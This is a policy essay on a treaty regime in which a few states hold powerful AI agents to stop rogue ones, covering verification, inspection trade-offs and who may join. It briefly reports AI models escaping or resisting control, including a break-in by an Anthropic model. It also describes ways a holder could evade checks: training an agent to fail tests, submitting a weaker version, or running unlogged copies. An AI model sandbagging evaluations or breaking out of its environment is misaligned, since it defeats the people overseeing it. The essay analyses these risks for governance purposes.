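Five holders are safest at the lower accident risk, because domination is then the main danger, while two are safest at the higher risk. A regime might therefore start small and admit more holders as agents became easier to control. However, the original members would have to agree to give up some of their power just when it had become safer to keep.

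Every holder in the world adds to the risk of an accident that could harm everyone, but a rival holder only helps prevent domination if it is independent and able to resist. Two American companies under one government's orders may amount to a single holder, as the events of June 2026 suggest. China's agents might deter the United States from attacking China, but they would do little to protect Americans from a coup by their own president. A tier of two great powers could therefore leave each country with only one effective holder at home.

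### Whether an open world would be worse

Supporters of a two-tier regime can reply that an open world would have all these dangers and more holders of agents. This reply is strong for accidents, because fifty holders, each with an independent 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster, would almost certainly cause at least one within 20 years. Thieves would also have more places to steal from, and an ambitious leader could acquire agents without joining any regime.

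The reply assumes that each holder would be about equally dangerous in both worlds. Enforcers' agents might be more dangerous than most because they would need powers for hunting rogues. Two holders with a 5% yearly risk each are about as likely to cause a disaster as ten with a 1% risk each. Enforcers might be more careful than ordinary developers, but their duty to stay ahead of rogue agents would limit how careful they could be.

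The reply is weaker on domination. In an open world, a government that used its agents against its citizens or neighbours might face others who had their own agents. This protection is uncertain, since rising costs and AI that speeds up AI research could leave one project far ahead even if no rule excluded anyone. But a two-tier regime would make it illegal for excluded parties to build the means to resist.

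The two-tier regime is therefore probably better than an open world if accidents are the greater danger and its members guard their agents well. That does not make it better than a ban on powerful agents for everyone. If such a ban held, there would be no authorised agents that could escape, be stolen or be misused.

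## Checking the enforcers

Excluded states would need a way to check that the holders were keeping their promises to pass no agents on, to stay within agreed limits on the number and capability of the agents they run, and to use them only against rogue agents. Rival holders would want to check the same things about each other. Nuclear inspection is a poor guide because it concentrates on states without nuclear weapons.

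### Whether holders pass agents on

A holder might give an agent to an ally as a favour, or to make trouble for a rival. The NPT forbids nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons and non-nuclear states from receiving them, and its wording is broad. In the text UNODA publishes, the ban on receiving weapons also covers the transfer "of control over such weapons".

Inspectors could measure the data leaving a holder's data centres, since a cap on outgoing traffic would slow the transfer of an agent to an ally as much as it would slow a theft. They could also check a chip registry, which should show whether an ally has the many advanced chips needed to run a powerful agent.

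The holder could avoid the cap by carrying the file out of the building, because a two-terabyte model fits on a wallet-sized drive. Or it could keep the agent at home and let the ally send it orders over the internet, so no file would cross a border and the ally would need no chips. A treaty could use the NPT's wording to ban the transfer of control as well. Inspectors would then have to find out whose orders an agent was following, and they couldn't do that by metering traffic.

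### How many agents, and how capable

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range weapons (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). Agents are much harder to count because the same file can run as one copy or as ten thousand, depending on the hardware. If each copy needs eight chips, 80,000 chips can run 10,000 copies. An engineer who halved the chips per copy would double the number of copies overnight, and an inspector walking through the building would see no difference.

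Limits on computing are more practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives typical figures from regulatory proposals: a ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations for one training run, and a threshold of 10²⁰ calculations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster at that threshold would reach the training ceiling in about 28 hours. An inspector who came once a year would almost certainly miss a forbidden run, so the regime would need continuous records.

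Better algorithms also make any fixed ceiling obsolete. The same paper suggests that an expert panel could lower the ceiling whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computing. But the holders would have to accept each reduction, and a holder that had just found a better algorithm would be reluctant to reveal it.

Testing the agents directly would give excluded states more of the information they want. But a holder could submit a weaker version, or train its agent to fail the tests that matter. Tests also cover only dangers that someone has thought of. For that reason, *Toward a Global Regime* favors limiting computing and using tests of general ability only to adjust the limit.

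### What the agents are used for

A holder could record every order it gave an agent and every action the agent took, and deposit sealed copies with an outside body. Inspectors could then compare the records with the attacks that other countries reported. This would work well against a careless holder, but a determined one would run a second copy of the agent that kept no records, or would claim that its target was a rogue.

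An agent's purpose is hard to check because searching a foreign network for a rogue agent involves much the same actions as stealing secrets from it. Governments faced a similar problem with aircraft between the world wars. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. The problem is harder with agents, because an air force needed time to turn airliners into bombers, while a holder could change an agent's purpose with a new instruction.

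The most promising remedy is probably to require enforcers to justify their operations as well as record them. A government that holds agents might have to show an international panel, within days of each operation, why it believed the target was a rogue. This would not prevent abuse, but a government that kept producing weak evidence would lose the trust its privilege depends on.

### Who gets inspected under the NPT

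Article III of the NPT requires "each non-nuclear-weapon State Party" to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of records, seals, cameras and inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. They accept safeguards under "voluntary offer agreements", which cover only some of their non-military sites and materials.

Hiroshima Prefecture's regular survey of nuclear disarmament (2026) lists ten facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that were under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards or held safeguarded material in 2024. France and Britain had three each, China had two, and Russia and the United States had one each. The IAEA worked at more than 1,300 facilities worldwide that year. France had 17 facilities open to regular inspection, and the IAEA chose three of them and visited those ten times. Britain's nuclear regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections. The IAEA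 does not publish its own figures for the five states, so outsiders rely on what each government chooses to report.

An earlier edition of the survey, Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024), gives the same number and types of facilities for 2022. It adds that the United States makes all its civilian nuclear facilities eligible for safeguards, though the one facility under safeguards was a storage site.

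The five nuclear-weapon states may also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the material in the selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards" as the agreements allow.

There is some logic to this, since safeguards exist to show that a state is not making bombs, and the treaty accepts that the five have them. Inspecting a French enrichment plant reveals almost nothing about French warheads. The five made their offers to ease complaints that the treaty discriminates, but the complaints have continued. In 2025, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on the five to accept the same comprehensive safeguards as everyone else.

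An AI regime that copied this arrangement would inspect a Brazilian hospital group's data centre but take the word of the American or Chinese agency running the world's strongest agents. The holders of those agents would have less excuse for avoiding inspection than the five do, because they would have promised specific limits that inspectors could try to check.

### After New START

The five have limited their arsenals only through treaties with one another, mainly those between Washington and Moscow. Under New START, the two sides exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes and shared information from missile tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in early 2023. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join any future talks. Russia halted the exchanges,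 and the United States did the same. The treaty's limits still applied for its last three years, but the two sides gave each other much less information about whether they were complying.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Four months earlier, Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its central limits for another year, but President Trump did not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Trump wanted a new treaty instead, and talks that included China. Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, described the two countries as living without arms control and the United States as unwilling to negotiate under current conditions.

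The mood improved in the autumn. In September, the Kremlin called talks "long overdue" (The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026)). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). One hopeful sign was that Xi's remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

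Excluded states had no say in any of this. The exchanges stopped over the war in Ukraine, and China dropped nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. If holders of AI agents verified only each other, an unrelated dispute could end the checking while the agents kept running.

### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse arms inspections because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an enemy. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

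In their model, one state could secretly build weapons and another watches it. Under a deal, the first state agrees not to build, and the second rewards it with better terms on whatever they dispute. The first state keeps its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret building succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices a round that hasn't succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the most the watcher can offer as a reward. G is what the builder gains from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. k is the cost of building, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the builder can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

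With illustrative values of 20 for S, 60 for G, 1 for k and 0.95 for δ, the watcher needs to notice only 16% of failed attempts if each attempt has a 10% chance of success. That share rises to 43% if the chance is 20%, and to 78% if it is 30%. The watcher needs to notice a larger share when attempts are likely to succeed quickly, because it has fewer chances to notice before one succeeds. AI is probably one of the more demanding cases, given how quickly OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's restricted model.

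Inspections can also reveal so much that the watcher will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal, and the inspected state then won't let it in. Suppose that inspections good enough to notice more than 30% of attempts would also show the watcher where to strike. The deal would then work if building had a 10% chance of success, but at 20% no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections gave away nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

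Their main example of failure is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also ran his personal security, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Washington took his resistance as evidence that he had something to hide, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

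The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, shows how negotiators can soften the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. It later devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

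Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why the interwar naval treaties limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, while talks on air and land forces failed. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how little war material it had. But Coe and Vaynman chose their cases partly for variety, and governments that dislike arms control can always cite security as a reason to refuse inspection.

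### Why the trade-off may be sharper for agents

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. Agents, like cyber weapons, lack these advantages. Showing an agent to an inspector can also ruin it, which isn't a problem with warships.

Inspecting an enforcer's AI agent can make it less effective, whereas a tank works just as well after a rival has counted it. An agent that can break into a certain kind of server may depend on a flaw that the server's owners don't know about. If an inspector sees the agent use the flaw and tells anyone, the owners can patch it, and the agent loses that ability everywhere at once. A full set of test results could do more damage by showing a rival, or a rogue agent's builder, which attacks the enforcer's agent fails to stop. An inspector with access to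 the model's weights could copy them.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections pose a greater security risk when other secrets are kept at the same site. A data centre that runs enforcement agents might also process intelligence or military plans, and showing inspectors its security measures would help anyone who wanted to steal the agents or sabotage the site.

Some features of AI help the inspectors. Private companies own most of the large data centres in the United States, and Coe and Vaynman think inspecting civilian firms in open societies carries fewer risks. Digital checks can also be narrow, since a machine that answers only yes or no reveals less than a human inspector would see on site. The trade-off is therefore likely to be mildest for checks on hardware and worst for checks on what an agent can do and how it does it.

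A neutral inspectorate might avoid the problem by telling each holder only whether the other was complying. It would have to keep out spies, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do. Its leaks could also be far more damaging than theirs, because a spy who copied an agent would have the weapon itself rather than photographs of a palace that somebody still had to attack.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

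Chip accounting starts with a registry like the one in the Secure Chips Agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds reports on how data centres use their chips, which inspectors could compare with what they find on site. In one scheme, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer is late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is doing.

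The supply chain makes this approach easier. In the paper's comparison, each type of export-controlled nuclear-related product has 6 to 59 makers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But this concentration is more useful against excluded states than against holders. These few companies are likely to be in the holders' own countries or those of close allies, and a government could order one of them to leave a shipment off the registry.

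*Toward a Global Regime* also lists hardware controls, such as built-in limits on a chip's calculations and licences that a chip needs to keep working. It is hard to decide who should license an enforcer's chips. An enforcer that licensed itself would be under no control. If a rival issued the licence, it could switch off the defence during a crisis.

Large training sites are hard to hide. Haydn Belfield's 2024 paper, which also proposed the usage reports, estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites and spies could find a site of that size without anyone's permission. Running an agent after training takes less power in any one place. A holder could spread its copies over dozens of ordinary data centres, where they would look like any other customer's work.

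### Outside tests and people who talk

Outside evaluators can examine what hardware checks miss. Belfield proposes that government institutes test models, with special access to them and perhaps to their weights. Developers would also have to make a structured case that a planned training run was safe, as nuclear power station operators do for their plants. The evaluators' independence depends on what they are allowed to see. METR's reviews of Anthropic, for example, were based on the company's own report.

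A test modelled on the INF sensor could check an enforcer's agent while keeping the agent's flaws and methods secret. Both sides could design a sealed test that ran on the enforcer's own machines and reported only whether the agent was above or below the agreed limit. The enforcer might still load a weaker agent for the test, so inspectors would also need proof that the model tested was the one in service. A digital fingerprint of the model file could provide this if inspectors could also sample the machines running agents in service.

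Staff may know about a second copy or a false log that no instrument would find. Inspectors could interview engineers in private, and a treaty could protect staff who came forward on their own. Iraq, for example, concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors learned the truth only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The accounts of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI also came from people who talked.

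A two-tier regime can't count on insiders to reveal violations. Engineers who work on a military agent would face prison for revealing secrets, and in a closed state they might face worse. There will also be fewer witnesses if enforcers replace staff with AI systems. Enforcers could agree to keep a minimum number of people in jobs where they would see a violation, such as running data centres and approving operations. That would also make it harder for a leader to turn the agents against the public.

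### Sampling, and the sites nobody declared

Random inspections can deter cheating without covering every site. If a share *c* of sites are cheating and inspectors pick *m* sites at random, the chance that they visit at least one cheating site is about 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵐ. If 2% of sites are cheating, the chance that 100 inspections all land on honest sites is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so the inspectors have an 87% chance of visiting at least one cheating site. They would need 228 inspections to raise this to 99%.

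The calculation assumes that inspectors never miss a violation. This is optimistic for AI, since a data centre can delete a forbidden agent, or move it to another city, while inspectors are still at the front gate. If they miss half of the violations, 100 inspections have only a 63% chance of success. Continuous records would be more useful for AI than surprise visits.

Hidden sites weaken the method more, because inspectors can sample only the sites on a list. The table shows how the chance of visiting at least one cheating site changes as more sites are missing from that list.

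| Share of listed sites that cheat | 50 inspections | 100 inspections | 200 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| 1%, because the holder has hidden half its cheating sites | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| None, because the holder has hidden them all | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the bottom row, inspectors could visit every listed site every day and find nothing, because a holder that planned to cheat would have every reason to do it at an unlisted site. A long run of clean inspections would mislead other states if they took it as proof of good behaviour.

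Inspectors would therefore have to look for hidden sites as well as violations at known ones. They could compare the number of chips that factories produced with the number they found. Suppose the registry lists a million chips and inspectors can account for 980,000. The other 20,000 may have broken or been lost in resale, or they may be in a hidden data centre, where they could run 2,500 agents at eight chips per copy. A 2% error would be acceptable in most inventories, but here it could hide an entire force. Inspectors could use electricity records, satellite images and information from defectors to help narrow the gap, though they would find a large training site far more easily than a small one that ran finished agents.

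### What American states require

No treaty imposes any of these checks on the companies that hold the strongest models today. In the United States, three states come closest to imposing a general duty of openness.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, which matters because outsiders can't examine those models. The law also protects whistleblowers, chiefly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

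New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is small for companies of that size.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Until then, state officials and the public will depend largely on leaks, the companies' own reports, and reviews the companies agree to.

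These laws could give a treaty some of what it needs, such as a common format for incident reports and a profession of auditors familiar with frontier laboratories. But their reporting deadlines can't help when a company hasn't noticed an incident, and Anthropic was slow to notice a break-in by one of its models.

The laws also barely cover the promises an enforcer would make. They don't limit how many agents a company may run or how capable those agents may be, and they don't stop a company from supplying an agent to a friendly government. They are state laws that bind companies, so they wouldn't cover an agent that the Pentagon or a US intelligence agency ran itself, let alone one run by a Chinese state agency. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Kenyan or Indonesian government could read the published frameworks, but it would have no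 right to send an inspector, question an engineer or see an audit that a company kept private.

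## Who is admitted to the enforcer tier

Inspectors could not check everything the holders of powerful agents did, so excluded states would have to trust the holders to some degree. That trust would depend partly on who the holders were and how they gained their status. Earlier regimes chose their privileged members by cutoff date, victory in war, existing strength or technical skill. None of these criteria shows whether a state would be a careful or fair enforcer.

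### Four entry rules

| Regime | Who got the privilege | What the rule rewarded | How others can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | States that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 | Moving early | Only by an amendment that all five accept |
| UN Security Council (1945) | Five named states on the winning side of the Second World War | Victory | Election to a two-year seat, without a veto |
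| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Five naval powers, in fixed ratios | The size of existing fleets | No route, but outsiders could build freely |
| IAEA Board of Governors (1957) | States with advanced nuclear technology, and others elected by region | Skill and geography | By improving their technology or winning an election |

The UN Security Council is the closest thing to an enforcer tier, because the UN Charter gives it the main responsibility for keeping the peace. E-International Relations' *UN Security Council* explains that states cannot appeal its decisions and that its powers are used when the permanent members decide. Their seats have lasted far longer than the circumstances that produced them. Adding a permanent member requires amending the Charter, and each of the five current permanent members can block an amendment.

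The naval treaty gave the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Ratios let a regime include a weaker power without treating it as an equal, but they also put its lower rank in writing, which Japan came to resent. An AI treaty could divide chips the same way. If three countries shared a million chips in the ratio 5:5:3, the third would get about 231,000 and the others about 385,000 each. But if the third country's engineers halved the number of chips each copy of an agent needs, that country could run more copies than either partner.

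The IAEA's rule is the most flexible. Each year the outgoing Board picks the states most advanced in nuclear technology, including at least one from each of eight regions. The agency's member states elect the other 22 of the 35 governors for two-year terms. Politics can still override skill, as in 1977, when the Board gave Africa's seat for the most advanced state to Egypt, although South Africa, then under apartheid, had the stronger nuclear programme. A seat brings only a vote on how to run the agency, so the Board can be more inclusive than a group whose members hold dangerous agents.

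### What could justify the privilege

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has a right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. Enforcers could become popular by offering generous AI services, but they would still need a justification for their power.

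Buchanan and Keohane doubt that states' signatures are enough to make an institution legitimate, so excluded states could still have grounds to complain about their rank even if they had all signed the treaty. A government that abuses its own citizens has no legitimacy to give the institution, and a weak state that would suffer badly outside it hardly joins voluntarily. Their example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which states have to join to take an effective part in the world economy. A country that signs an AI treaty because it can't otherwise buy advanced chips is in much the same position. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, and suggest that states could reaffirm its treaties periodically.

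The enforcers would defend their status on performance, claiming that they make everyone safer by stopping rogue agents. Under Buchanan and Keohane's version of this test, they would fail if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. They would probably fail if AI services and controls on chips could stop rogue agents equally well without the dangers of an armed tier. Selective enforcement would also count against them. Buchanan and Keohane cite a finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s was more lenient with borrowers that had powerful patrons. An enforcer that destroyed a hostile state's secret project but overlooked an ally's would have the same fault.

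Accountability requires standards, information about whether the enforcers meet them, and some way to penalise failure. It also matters who can impose the penalty. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors. Two enforcers who answered only to each other would be accountable too, but not to anyone else. Excluded states would need their own way to penalise enforcers, but a strong penalty, such as cutting off an enforcer's chip supply, could weaken the defence against a rogue agent that was already loose.

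Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. Outsiders can reasonably assume the worst. Enforcers have a better excuse, because revealing an agent's methods can make the agent useless. But that excuse would rarely justify hiding the reasons for an operation after it was over.

A selection rule is fairer if it is public, outsiders can meet it, and it measures something relevant to the job. The NPT's cut-off date is public but doesn't meet the other two conditions. However, a fair rule may admit too many candidates. If 30 states and firms met a published safety standard and each had an independent 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years would be 99.8%. To admit only five of them, the regime would need another criterion, such as size, region or a lottery, which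 would have little to do with merit.

The last possible ground for admission is a duty attached to the privilege. The international relations theorist Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that great powers have special rights and duties that other states recognise. They help to keep order by managing their relations with each other and using their dominance over other states. To keep those states' acceptance, they have to avoid conspicuous breaches of order and satisfy some demands for just change. A two-tier treaty would make the enforcers' special position fully explicit, which Bull thought great powers could not do because international society rests on the equality of states.

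A duty is a weak justification if nobody can make its holders carry it out. Bull recognised that great powers could undermine world order as well as sustain it, according to *Bull's Political Vision* (2017). He later called the United States and the Soviet Union the "great irresponsibles".

*Great powers and outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) uses "legalised hegemony" for an arrangement in which a powerful elite of states has legal privileges and duties. Its members treat each other roughly as equals, and minor powers recognise their superior status as a political fact. Minor powers can still resent that status, so their recognition is weaker than approval. Simpson also studies how this legal order has treated "outlaw states". An enforcer tier would create outlaws too, and its members would have a large say in who they were.

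Even these tests may be too lenient for enforcers. Buchanan and Keohane designed theirs for bodies such as the WTO, which generally do not use force. Parties that could disable a country's computers without its permission would presumably need a stronger claim.

### The leading AI states

Almost any list of trusted enforcers would include the United States and China, since nobody could easily exclude them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned that two countries and a few companies have most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

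The two countries would do well on ability and badly on most of the other tests. Excluded states did not choose them and would have few ways to penalise them. Admitting countries because they lead also gives the third country a reason to catch up, as a cut-off date does. The strongest argument for admitting both is that each would probably resist a regime run by the other, and an enforcer tier that had to fight one of them would have failed. This is a practical reason to tolerate their membership, but it doesn't entitle them to it.

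### An alliance of democracies

Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, an offer Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off taking the same deal than competing.

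The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody could win such a race. He thought researchers were closer to building artificial general intelligence than to knowing how to control it, so the winning alliance would create something it could not control. He wanted the United States and China each to restrict such systems at home for its own protection, and to develop controllable AI tools.

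Reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have struggled to control unreleased models support Tegmark's warning. Amodei himself called for slower development in 2026. But if researchers learn to control powerful agents, Tegmark's main objection will no longer apply, and Amodei's fear of what autocracies could do with them will remain.

Democracy is a more relevant criterion for choosing enforcers than a test date, because courts, elections and a free press can restrain a government that misuses its agents. However, these checks mainly protect that government's own citizens. Buchanan and Keohane point out that democracies tend to neglect foreigners' interests and are richer on average. A regime that needed only democracies' consent could therefore work against the world's poorest people.

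China's leaders could meet the entry rule only by giving up their system of government, so they would probably see it as a threat and have more reason to sabotage the alliance's projects. The alliance would also need a rule for members that stopped being democratic. If the United States did, the other members would have to expel the country that ran most of the agents.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, Belfield makes the more modest claim that an American-led project with allies and companies could be more legitimate than one run by large technology companies or by one country. This seems right, since more governments could question a decision before an agent carried it out. But Belfield compares it only with other projects to build frontier AI, and excluded countries might prefer that nobody build frontier AI.

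### A firm more capable than most states

A leading AI company may be better able to stop a rogue agent than almost any government, so it would qualify as an enforcer if ability were the only test. But nobody outside the company has agreed to be policed by it. Its owners can vote out its directors, and its home government can give it orders. A foreign hospital can do neither, though it can stop being a customer.

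If the treaty left the firm out, the firm would still have its agents. The treaty could make the firm's home state responsible for it, which is how governments usually deal with private companies in international law. The American government clearly has the means to control such a firm, since it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models within hours in June. But that government would then be the real holder of the agents, and other countries would have to judge its fitness as well as the company's. If the firm itself became a party to the treaty, it would gain a status that most states lacked, and its home government could still overrule it.

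Customers could get some control through their contracts. At a summit in Barbados in November, an interviewer asked the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether a frontier lab should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the lab's models in an emergency. allAfrica reports that she agreed to both, and wanted the power to stop a service to be a condition of its sale. Such a switch could protect Barbados from a service it had bought but not from an agent that entered the bank from outside, so the duty to pay matters more in an enforcer regime.

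### An international body

An international body does best on consent and fair selection, because every state could help choose its governors. It could borrow the IAEA's mixture of technical and regional seats. But citizens would have little control over its officials. Buchanan and Keohane note that elected governments already leave many decisions to officials, and that an international body moves those decisions even further from voters. If someone took control of a body that held the only powerful agents, there would also be no equal to resist it. And the United States and China would have to hand over their own agents first, which raises the disputes that defeated the Baruch Plan.

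The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions with different members. Some tasks require every state to take part, while others may be possible only in small groups that share values, have the necessary technology or can move quickly. An enforcer regime could divide the work in this way, with a few parties running the agents and a much wider body setting their rules and judging their conduct. One drawback of overlapping institutions is that a state that dislikes one can turn to another, and an enforcer that lost a vote in the wider body might do the same.

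### The Paris Call and the UN's alternative

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Anyone willing to accept its principles could join them. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups as signers. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, including Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

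The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits the word from that passage. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the call sets no common limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak to be effective.

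The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Willingness to sign is a fair test for admission, but the Call gives its members no special right to powerful agents, so they are not an enforcer tier. The Call could gain some power over outsiders if governments followed Macron's suggestion to make market access depend on accepting its principles. The promises of the American companies that signed are also weaker because their government did not. If Washington ordered Anthropic or OpenAI to keep a model running, the company would probably have to choose between its promise and the law.

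At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework that includes every country and has independent, credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable too, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

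He argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 111 of the countries that took part were new to such talks. Their presence makes the process fairer, but Buchanan and Keohane would not consider that enough, since many governments don't represent their own people. The UN would also struggle to act without the states that have the strongest AI. Guterres concedes that institutions from the 1940s, including the UN, are not equipped for a shift of power from states to a few companies.

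A third proposal, two months older, falls between the two. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating a new institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. Such a body could supervise enforcers without holding any agents itself. The United States and China were not among the 20 countries either.

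### A capable state that never signed

Suppose a democracy with strong AI companies refuses to join a two-tier treaty and builds a powerful agent. Under international law, the treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't accepted it, so if the enforcers attack the project, they are using force against a country that has broken no promise. If they leave it alone, other states may wonder why they should stay in the treaty. If they admit the country to the enforcer tier, they reward its refusal. India never joined the NPT, yet in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to allow sales of civilian nuclear technology to it.

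The UN Security Council can bind states that haven't signed a treaty. In 2004 it ordered all states to take measures to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could pass a similar resolution about AI agents, but a permanent member could veto any action against itself or an ally.

Buchanan and Keohane don't think a single state's refusal should always be decisive. An institution that restrains unjust wars would not become illegitimate because a democracy waging such a war objected to it. By the same reasoning, the enforcers would have a fairly good case for acting if the country's agent was badly controlled and could harm others, but a much weaker one if it was as safe as their own. If it was that safe, the most defensible response would be to offer the country membership on published terms, with the same inspections that existing holders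 accept. Adding a holder would still create another place where something could go wrong.

### Promotion, rotation and removal

If a regime admits states on merit, an excluded state can't show that it handles powerful agents safely, because the rules forbid it to have any. The regime would have to judge it on other evidence, such as the security of its data centres, or let its staff train on an existing member's machines. Current members would have a reason to fail applicants, since each newcomer would reduce their own power, so an outside panel should probably make the assessment.

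Possession of the agents can't safely rotate among states, because a state whose turn had ended could secretly keep a copy, and its engineers would remember how to build another. Rotating the power to approve operations would be safer. Suppose two holders keep the agents, and a panel of seven, made up of both holders and five elected states, approves the rules for using them. If approval takes five votes, the holders need the support of at least three elected states. The panel could approve rules for emergencies in advance, so it wouldn't have to meet during an attack. It would still depend on the holders to obey it, because the agents would be on the holders' machines.

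Expulsion is even harder. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, so a permanent member can veto its own removal. An AI treaty could deny the accused member a vote, but after expulsion that member would still have its agents and might no longer accept inspections. The other members might do better to suspend its voting rights and stop selling it chips while keeping inspectors in place. The chip ban would take time to have an effect and would not work well against a country that made its own chips.

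An expiry date would give excluded states a regular chance to withdraw their consent. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed any member to end it, at the end of 1936 or later, with two years' notice. The NPT initially ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and gave up the chance to demand better terms at each renewal. AI changes so quickly that a term of three to five years might make more sense. But members might secretly prepare to race near the end of each term in case the treaty lapsed.

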